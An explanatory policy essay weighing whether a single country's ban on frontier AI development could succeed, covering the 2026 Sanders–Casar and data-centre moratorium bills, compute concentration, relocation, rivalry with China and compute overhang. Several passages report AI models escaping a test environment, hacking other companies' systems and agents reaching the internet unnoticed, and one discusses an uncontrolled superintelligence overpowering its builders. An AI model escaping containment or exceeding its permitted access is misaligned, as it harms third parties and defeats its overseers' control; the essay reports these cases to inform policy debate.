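# Could a National Ban on Frontier AI Development Work?

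## What a national ban would forbid, and who could impose one

A national ban on frontier AI development is a law in one country that forbids developing AI systems above some limit, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. In 2026 the best-known of these systems come from four American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI arm), and Chinese firms are their closest competitors. No country has yet passed such a law, but legislators in the United States and Britain each introduced one in September 2026.

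Most of the argument is about whether one country can achieve anything by acting alone. Critics of a ban expect the work to move abroad or rival states to continue their own. Some supporters answer that the United States has so much of the industry that it could stop or slow most of the dangerous work by itself. Others favour a conditional ban, which takes effect only once certain named states accept the same limits.

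The sponsors of these laws most fear superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump announced in September 2026 that he would use the word for AI in general, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The older, narrower meaning is what matters for a ban.

### How a frontier model is made

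To build a frontier model, a developer first buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips, installed in a data centre that supplies power, cooling and fast connections between machines. Researchers and engineers then choose the data, design the model and write the software that trains it.

The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In the main training run, the software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. In further training, the model attempts tasks such as programming, and the software adjusts the parameters to make good results more likely. After testing, the developer either keeps the parameters on its own machines and sells access, or publishes them for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model). Answering users' requests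 also takes computing power, often in the same data centres.

The usual measure of all this is compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train or run a system. One of the American bills relies on a figure of 10^25 operations. The common unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run gets 40% of that, ten thousand H100s reach 10^25 operations in about a month. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so ten thousand of them would be about 0.06% of the total.

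A law can regulate some of these ingredients much more easily than others. Officials can find a large data centre because it is a building with a grid connection, and few companies make the chips. A training run can't be seen from outside the building, but the developer knows roughly how much compute it will take before starting. Capabilities are harder to regulate because nobody can measure them until the system at least partly exists. Researchers would also keep what they already know, even if a government forbade them to do certain work.

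### Four kinds of ban

A ban on a capability forbids systems that can do certain things, however developers build them. It targets the danger directly, and it still applies if someone reaches the same capability with less compute. But a developer may not know in advance whether a planned system will have a banned capability.

A ban above a compute threshold forbids training runs that use more than a set number of operations, so a developer can tell beforehand whether a run is legal. But compute is only a stand-in for danger. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks because its developers selected training data more carefully.

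A ban on building data centres would leave existing ones running, so a developer could keep training new models with the chips it has. The ban would also restrict much more than frontier development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, although their share is growing.

A ban on release forbids developers from offering a system to all or part of the public without permission. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill (reproduced on Congress.wiki), would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they comply with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The US government has already used a restriction of this type. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain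 licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The episode shows how fast a government can cut off access to a model, but it is little evidence about halting development, because the order restricted who could receive the models and left Anthropic free to train stronger ones.

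### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They wrote it after a summer of incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it believed was isolated and had reached the production systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Sanders's office cited this in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as evidence that companies are losing control of their products. Woodward and Rogoyski argue instead that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment, and that talk of models "going rogue" shifts the blame away from those human decisions. Either reading leaves a case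 for regulation, though the second is a stronger argument for containment rules than for a ban.

The sponsors have published the full text, along with a section-by-section summary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, sets out the main provisions. The permanent part is a capability ban. Nobody could develop or deploy a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The wording moved during September. In the outline they issued on the 3rd, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and also any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Exceeding people in most domains is a higher bar than matching them in many. (How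 an inspector would test for either is a question about enforcement.)

Alongside its capability ban, the bill would immediately but temporarily halt development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Development could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The bill sets no date for that, so the length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government sets up the department. Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

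Accounts differ on one provision. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Stan, working from the sponsors' summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because a flat ban on systems that can deceive people would apply well below the level of superintelligence.

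Individuals who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the outline calls the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the forced dissolution of a firm. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that anyone had built. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The domestic measures would take effect without waiting for those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to this.

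### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced this earlier bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, after announcing the policy with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The bill would stop the construction of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones from the day of enactment (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

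A site can meet the definition in two ways, though news accounts tend to reduce it to "20 megawatts". A site of any size qualifies if its owner develops or runs AI models on it "at scale". A site also qualifies if its peak power load exceeds 20 megawatts and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling on the hardware. This second test would cover a suitable building before anyone had trained a model in it. Twenty megawatts is enough for something like 14,000 H100s with their servers and cooling, which could perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks. So the thresholds in the two Sanders bills, one in power and one in operations, correspond to machines of about the same size.

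Lifting the moratorium would take a new law that expressly ends it and meets conditions that go well beyond safety. The law would have to provide for federal review of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, and share the industry's wealth with the public. It would also have to ensure that new data centres do not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that they create union jobs and have the consent of the communities around them. With these conditions, the moratorium could last a very long time. In the meantime, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites.

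The bill's other main provision would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export of semiconductors, and of products that contain them, to any country without comparable laws if the buyer meant to use them in an AI data centre or to train or deploy AI models at scale. The prohibition would also cover re-export from one foreign country to another. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' plain-language summary, presents this as a way to promote international coordination on AI safety. Its practical effect would depend on the chip supply chain.

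### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. The moratorium went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* page showed no further progress by May, and PolicyRisk, another tracker, listed no cosponsors in April. The superintelligence bill had no number yet on the day it was introduced. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Associated Press report that ran as Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

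Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce both. The new Congress would be more receptive, though the proposals come from the Democrats' progressive wing and the party's other members have not committed to a ban. Trump could veto either bill. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described AI as a race that the United States is winning. A federal ban before 2029 would therefore require Trump to change his mind or two-thirds of each house to override his veto.

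### Where the firms, chips and researchers are

By most measures the United States has several times as much AI computing power as any other country. In May 2025 it hosted about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, according to Epoch AI, while China hosted 15%. Germany, Japan and France, once strong in supercomputing, had only marginal shares. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to a later Epoch AI count. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data to put China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power.

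The first number is based on where the machines are and the second on who owns them, and some American-owned machines are abroad. The distinction has legal consequences for a ban because a government can send inspectors to buildings on its soil and can also give orders to companies headquartered there. The United States leads by a wide margin on both measures. Training is even more concentrated. Using Epoch's database of notable models as of August 2026, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models.

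The developers are also concentrated in a few countries. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China the two "producer states" and describe every other country as dependent to some degree. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models but trail the American frontier. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tried to measure the gap by testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. It completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5.

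American companies design most AI chips, and Nvidia's alone supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, but a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI reports. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, has a small but growing share. Researchers are the part of the industry least concentrated in the United States. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a digest from the bank MUFG, reproduces a count by The Economist in which China and the United States both have far more top AI researchers than other countries. The count is based on where researchers work, and they can move more easily than data centres can.

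An American ban is therefore the central case. It would cover most of the leading developers and most of the computing hardware, and the US government has the most influence over chip exports. If a ban by the United States alone could not work, a ban by any other single country probably couldn't either. The United States also has the most to give up, which is a large part of why its politicians resist a ban.

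A ban by China alone would remove American developers' closest competitor and the main source of strong open-weight models. They would carry on, but would lose their most common argument for moving fast. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would create criminal offences around developing AI able to subvert or displace human authorities, and would oblige the government to seek a global ban. Bills of this type rarely become law. If this one did, it would constrain researchers in Britain, above all at Google DeepMind in London, while Google's data centres elsewhere kept running. The European Union has a large market but little AI hardware; Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have about 5% of world compute in 2031. American firms could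 lose customers if the EU banned release, but an EU ban on development would stop very little. A British or EU ban would matter mainly as an example to other countries or as a step towards a treaty.

### What would count as working

People who disagree about whether a ban would "work" often have different outcomes in mind. Three tests keep them apart.

The first test is whether development stops at home. Developers inside the country would have to halt the forbidden work, including work they could do quietly on machines they already own. A law that only delays public release fails this test, even if every company obeys it.

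The second question is whether the work relocates. Relocation means that a banned activity moves to another country, whether an existing firm takes it there or new firms start it up. It is a matter of degree. If a tenth of the researchers leave and spend three years rebuilding with worse chips, the ban has still delayed the work. A Chinese laboratory that continues a project it would have pursued anyway is not relocation, although it may matter more than any firm that leaves.

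Such a laboratory bears on the third test, which is whether the ban leaves the world, or at least the banning country, safer than it would otherwise have been. Without a ban, American companies would likely go on racing, which is also dangerous. A ban could pass the first two tests and fail this one if a less careful developer abroad took the lead. It could also do badly on the second and still pass the third if the work that moved went slowly enough for safety research to catch up. The result may even differ between the world and the banning country. Slower frontier development could lower the risk that anyone loses control of an AI system while leaving the United States weaker against a rival that kept building. People who mainly fear loss of control will judge that outcome very differently from people who mainly fear China.

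## The case that a national ban would fail

When Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called it a profound mistake. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that Americans would lose medical and economic benefits while China continued development. Other opponents add that American companies and researchers would continue their work in another country. The objections about China and relocation depend on different facts and are easier to judge separately, though people often combine them as "it will just happen somewhere else".

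### Relocation

The relocation argument is that a ban would move frontier development abroad, to a worse place, rather than stop it. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, made a strong version of this argument in *Press Play To Continue*, a week after Sanders introduced the data-centre moratorium. He thinks the present state of the industry is lucky because progress depends on enormous data centres that governments can easily find, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If the United States paused alone, he expects that computing power, money and researchers would eventually regroup abroad. The people who rebuilt the industry would have learned from the first ban to avoid countries where voters can shut them down. One willing host would be enough, and it would have a political motive as well as an economic one, since defying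 Washington is popular in many countries.

If Leicht is right, a ban could be harmful as well as useless. The Commerce Department was able to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June because Anthropic is an American company. It would have much less power over a successor firm that another government had invited in.

Both Sanders bills would use export controls to prevent this. Leicht replies that chip supply chains can move over time and that a host country could gather chips already abroad. He also doubts that strong controls would survive Congress. A ban could pass only with votes from people who care mainly about jobs, the environment or the power of large companies, and he expects them to trade away the provisions that matter most for safety. The bills offer a little support for this, since the March bill makes some limits on chip exports mandatory and the September bill does not. But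 Sanders sponsored both, so the change is weak evidence about bargaining.

For the argument to hold, researchers and investors must be legally and practically able to leave, but American law may give the government ways to stop them. Some other country must have the chips and electricity, or be able to get them. The work must also resume soon enough that the delay isn't worthwhile. Leicht's "eventually" doesn't specify how long this would take, and if the industry took ten years to rebuild, many supporters would call the ban a success.

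The relocation argument would be wrong if, several years into a ban, nobody abroad was training frontier models with people or money that had left the country. Until some country passes a ban, the closest test is whether a leading American developer could train its next model entirely abroad, without hardware that the US government controls.

### The 2023 debate about catching up

AI-safety writers had much of this argument in 2023. That spring the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the autumn researchers debated pauses on an online forum. Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought*, his survey of the debate, that the debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month version. Companies would probably spend those months preparing their next big training run anyway, and they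 would have better chips when the pause ended.

Participants called this last problem a compute overhang. AI improves partly because researchers find better methods and partly because hardware gets cheaper. A ban on training does not stop hardware from getting cheaper, so when the ban ends, developers can use several years of hardware improvements at once.

Nora Belrose put numbers on it in *AI pause will likely backfire*. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips would be 16 times as cost-effective after a ten-year pause and 256 times after a twenty-year one. Developers might then jump several generations in one step, with little chance to find and fix faults along the way. Belrose also expected a Western pause to push work abroad. The researchers who switched to foreign laboratories would be those who cared least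 about safety, and some could do it by working remotely. Other governments would take the opportunity to get ahead. (She opposed a global pause as well, because she thought the world government needed to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny.)

How much the overhang matters depends on how much of the lost progress developers recover. If they recover half of it after a three-year pause, the pause has delayed them by eighteen months. If they recover 90%, the delay is under four months, and they have squeezed most of three years' progress into a much shorter period. Nobody has a good estimate of how much they would recover.

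The risk of overhang also depends on the kind of ban. The temporary halt in the Sanders-Casar bill would stop large training runs, but the bill's main provisions would not limit buying chips or building data centres during the halt. The data-centre moratorium would prevent most of that stockpiling inside the United States. The permanent ban on superintelligence would not end in a sudden rush unless Congress repealed it. If a country paused and then resumed development, and progress was no faster than before the pause, the worry about overhang would prove mistaken.

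### Rivalry

The rivalry argument applies even if no developers move abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's AI talks with China, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark to argue against it. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026) reports that he told an audience the same week that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had warned that China would "dominate us" if it won (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026). *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council in September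 that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it.

AI companies had made a milder form of the argument in March 2025, when advising the White House on its AI Action Plan. They were not responding to a proposed ban. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) complained mostly about state laws. He wrote that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and that China benefited from "regulatory arbitrage" because states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Google told the government that policy decisions would shape the outcome of the global competition. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the companies disagreed about what those policies should be.

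OpenAI had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but later events have supported its point about uneven enforcement. In 2026 the US government restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but left Chinese open-weight models alone after American technology companies objected to action against them, according to the Center for American Progress.

The companies' position has since shifted. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, that urged the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development. But Anthropic asked for a verifiable way to slow down in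 coordination with others and did not endorse an American halt.

Spelled out, the rivalry argument has four steps:

1. China continues frontier development after the United States stops.
2. Chinese developers pass the point where the Americans stopped, before the ban has achieved its purpose.
3. The country in the lead can impose terms on everyone else.
4. That country keeps control of the systems it builds.

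Some national-security writers are almost certain that China would continue developing frontier AI if the United States stopped. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI agreements because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey a limit because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms-control agreements. If China would break limits it had signed, it is unlikely to copy an American law. But these precedents involve other governments and other weapons, and the evidence on what Beijing wants from AI is more mixed. The Center for American Progress also notes that Bessent's objection, that the United States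 can't pause because China won't, depends on China's position. A Chinese offer to pause might change the answer, though the think tank admits that it might not.

Chinese developers might keep working through an American ban without overtaking the United States. Bessent's estimates of the American lead vary. In April he put it at three to six months, as Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In May he described China as "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. If the April figure is right, a year-long ban could easily give China the lead. But that figure reflects how quickly Chinese developers reproduce what Americans have already done, and they may be slower at going beyond it. The White House accuses them of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger,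 model, and a ban would leave them with no new American models to distil.

Amodei thinks denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment could also hold them back for a few years. He would use the time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead of them. If the controls work as well as Amodei hopes, a supporter of a ban could use those years to halt development instead.

The claim that the leader sets the terms is harder to assess. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the related idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up those rules. This gives only limited support to a ban, because a lead shrinks when the country behind keeps working, and under a ban the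 United States would have stopped. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, but this is irrelevant to a ban, which is meant to prevent it.

A better reason for doubt is that the United States has led for years without being able to dictate to China. Its lead does give it some influence. Bessent said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only because America was ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Opponents of a ban can therefore argue that a country that stopped first might lose the leverage it needs to get others to stop. By November the two governments had agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to compare ways of testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but neither measure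 would slow development.

A future lead in AI could be much more powerful than the present one, especially if AI systems begin to improve themselves. But supporters of a ban think developers are most likely to lose control in that situation, and a government that had lost control of its AI could not impose terms on anyone. The rivalry argument is therefore strongest if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but many supporters of a ban believe that it is close and that its makers can't control it.

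The argument would fail at its first step if China also halted frontier AI development and outsiders could verify it. If China continued, the argument would weaken if Chinese models stopped improving once they matched the last American ones. The claim that the leading country sets the terms would look weak if some country held a long, clear lead and gained little power from it.

### How the two can come apart

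China could overtake the United States even if a US ban on frontier development kept American researchers and chips at home. A ban could also fail to stop the work without China taking the lead, if the leading American firms moved to a Gulf state while a chip shortage held China back.

The two arguments also weaken each other. If American firms could move to a friendly country and lose little by it, they could still compete with China, so an opponent who presses both arguments at full strength has to explain where the firms would go. Restrictions on moving chips and expertise out of the country might prevent relocation, but they would not affect a Chinese laboratory that already has its own staff and hardware. Dealing with that laboratory would require an agreement with China or some way of slowing its programme.

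### Cost

The remaining objection is that the country would give up enormous benefits and get nothing in return. The benefits ITIF lists are faster medical breakthroughs, scientific research, higher productivity and lower costs for families. Dodge and Hochberg add military power, and say that developing AI as quickly as possible is the only plausible way to keep an advantage over adversaries that are already turning it into weapons.

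The claim that a ban brings "nothing in return" depends on AI development moving abroad or China overtaking. If either happens, the sacrifice may well be pointless. If neither does, the ban has a benefit. The sacrifice could still be too great, but Castro would have to show that by weighing it against the benefit.

In the ITIF statement, he calls the benefits of AI "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative. This comparison is uneven, because the tangible benefits come from existing systems, which a ban on developing stronger ones need not take away. The country would lose the extra benefits of systems that nobody has built yet. Those benefits are also a prediction, though perhaps a good one given how useful existing systems have become. The worst risks also come from future systems, but they have become less speculative since July's incidents, in which OpenAI's models escaped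 a test environment.

If a ban pushed the research abroad, Americans could still buy drugs discovered there, though they would lose the jobs, profits and tax revenue. They could not count on buying the best military systems, least of all from a rival, so the military argument about what the country would lose is the hardest to answer. The economic argument would be much weaker if doctors, scientists and companies kept finding valuable new uses for existing models during a halt.

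## The case that one country can act alone

Few people argue that a country should stop regardless of what others do. In Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, an opponent keeps attacking unilateral pauses while the supporter explains that he wants an agreement with China. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter says. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping, who writes that the goal is not for one country to cease research and fall behind. The protest group PauseAI also asks for a treaty, because it believes countries can't be expected to risk their competitive advantage alone.

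Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, is a partial exception. She calls an international pause ideal, but personally thinks a pause by one country would still make the world safer than no pause, because it would slow development everywhere. She doesn't speak for the wider movement. PauseAI has cut ties with her organisation, according to the LessWrong thread *pauseai has officially disendorsed pauseai us*.

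The Sanders-Casar bill is a bigger exception, since its domestic measures would take effect whether or not other countries acted. Four arguments support acting alone. Some come from writers who want regulation rather than a ban, so they don't always justify a ban.

### Protection from the country's own systems

If developers build a system they can't control, the people nearest to it are in danger first. A government can remove that danger without other governments' cooperation, just as it can close an unsafe reactor while other countries keep theirs running.

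The incidents of summer 2026 made this more concrete. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. The office says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

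*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) extends the argument to superintelligence. People who want to race assume that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control could also defeat the state that built it. The paper takes no position on how likely that is. A country that builds no superintelligence avoids two further dangers the paper describes, which remain even if the builders keep control. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. And the few people in charge of the finished system, whether in a company or in the security services, would have the means to stage a coup.

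The obvious objection is that a national ban would not stop development in other countries. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favour a worldwide halt, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so preventing it requires global enforcement. In Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical example, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the US government considers equally bad. If it cares only about its own survival, it will build superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

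But that example assumes the Chinese danger disappears if America builds first. If American success only halved that danger, the combined risk from building would be about 19%, nearly the same as the 20% risk from holding back. The comparison depends on how far one country's success would stop the other's project, which nobody knows.

The argument is stronger for smaller accidents than for a global takeover. A domestic ban would prevent a runaway American system from breaking into American hospitals or power companies, even if China has accidents of its own. But it hardly matters where a system that takes over the world is built, so an American ban protects Americans from one only if it reduces the chance that anyone builds it, or at least delays it.

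### What ControlAI would ban alone

The campaign group ControlAI accepts the self-protection argument for one kind of ban but rejects unilateral action for another. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to building it. Precursors include computing power and the AI systems already in use.

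Leahy and Alfour think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence alone. In their view nobody could control such a system, so the country would lose nothing it could have used. Precursors to superintelligence are different because they are useful. Armies use them in combat, biologists use them in research, and AI now does most software development tasks. A country that stopped building data centres by itself would give up economic and military strength and hope that its rivals did the same. Leahy and Alfour call this unilateral disarmament.

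They also doubt that a data-centre ban would prevent superintelligence. Companies could spend the money on better algorithms instead. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, and an equivalent now costs about $73. With gains like that, existing data centres could run much stronger systems. Companies could also build new data centres abroad.

The data-centre moratorium doesn't meet this standard, but the permanent part of the Sanders-Casar bill does. The bill's temporary halt on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations is harder to classify. It looks more like a ban on a precursor, because it covers systems well short of superintelligence, including useful ones.

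The distinction has two weaknesses. First, if developers reach superintelligence, they will do it by making each precursor a little better than the last. A ban on only the final step leaves them free to get very close to it, and they may take that step without recognising it. Second, the claim that the United States gives up nothing by banning superintelligence is true only if nobody can control one. If there is a fair chance that China could, an American ban on superintelligence is disarmament too.

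### Slowing the leader to slow the followers

Elmore thinks a lone pause would help because competitors would no longer have American frontier research to imitate. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe how this imitation works, calling AI knowledge "leaky". Companies release models that others build on, researchers change jobs, and developers train on the outputs of stronger models. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

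Followers can learn a lot even when the leader publishes nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked at scale, so they knew where to put their effort. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, four months later.

Abiri's figures fit this account. In 2024 private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, and the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Yet during that year the American lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, partly because both countries' best models were nearing the top of the scale. Copying would explain how Chinese developers caught up with so much less money, but so would good research of their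 own. Abiri notes that DeepSeek worked with weaker, export-restricted chips, and that the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods. The more they relied on their own research to catch up, the less an American halt would slow them.

Even without that effect, a halt by the leader delays the whole world somewhat. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a result that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites. Suppose American developers stop today and Chinese developers continue at their usual pace. The Chinese match the last American model in seven months, and every later advance arrives seven months later than it would have. If they slow to half speed after catching up, because they have nobody to follow, they take 31 months to reach the level Americans would have reached in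 12. A smaller lead means a shorter delay, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at only two to three months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore treats an American pause as a short-term measure and suggests that, without a significant lead, the United States would probably have to pause together with China.

Opponents reply that a ban like this would use up the American lead for nothing. If Congress repealed it before there was any agreement, the two countries would be level, and neither could pause for safety checks without falling behind, just when systems are most dangerous. A month of delay would do more good then than it does now. This is a serious objection to an early pause, but it assumes that American developers would use their lead to be careful, and they are also racing each other.

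### Why second place might be tolerable

The case for racing depends on second place being ruinous. Arbel and Tokson think it isn't, because AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing that ended the space race, and rivals soon copy whatever the leader achieves. A country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. If that is the plan, they argue, politicians should say so. They also expect the economic rewards to be modest, since users switch easily between models. The Asia Society makes a similar point about weapons, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years.

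Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which they attribute to factories, capital and practical know-how that are much harder to copy than software. AI that improves itself is also a difficult case for their argument, because a small lead might then grow very quickly. They answer that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would limit progress, so a rival could catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that such a lead would last, but they are predictions about a process that has barely begun.

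In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri doubts that a lead in AI lasts, or that winning the race adds more security than hasty development takes away. In his view, rivals soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities, and everyone is left with weaker safeguards. If racing makes the winner less safe, a country that gives up first place loses less than it seems to.

His argument only partly applies to a ban, though. He says that it holds whether very powerful AI arrives in five years, in fifty, or never, because sensible rules do little harm if such AI never arrives. A ban would do a lot of harm in that case, because the country would have given up years of progress for nothing. He argues for regulation, and so do Arbel and Tokson, who think an American lead is worth having and expect development to continue.

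A bigger difficulty is that a ban would stop a country from copying the leader, which is how a country in second place stays close. A country with a ban would fall further behind every month. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would let one state dominate another, but they think a very large one might. If AI advances through a series of levels, a country at level 30 might be unable to dominate a rival at level 29 but able to overwhelm one at level 15, and an indefinite ban could leave a country that far behind.

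Supporters can answer that the country would keep its nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of the systems behind American, Russian and Chinese deterrents are not networked and would be hard to disable with AI. The country would also keep its chips and engineers, so it could resume development. The argument therefore works best for a ban that the government reviews every year or two in light of what rivals are doing.

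### Making an offer believable

The last argument is about how other governments would interpret a halt. Arbel and Tokson describe AI rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like preparations for attack and lead the other side to take more precautions of its own. A country that stops gives its rival less reason to hurry. It also makes its calls for restraint more credible, since other governments can easily ignore a country that asks for restraint while its own companies speed up.

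Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. They wrote in 2025 that the world was not yet in a true race, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. In those conditions, an American sprint to get ahead could start one. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race anyway.

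Their own illustrative scores show why that matters. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, but a country that holds back alone gets 0. Katzke and Futerman use different numbers and also put the lone abstainer last. Both analyses therefore support reassuring a rival, but neither shows that a country should carry on alone if the reassurance fails. (The answer can change if a state fears loss of control enough, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find in a model of their own.)

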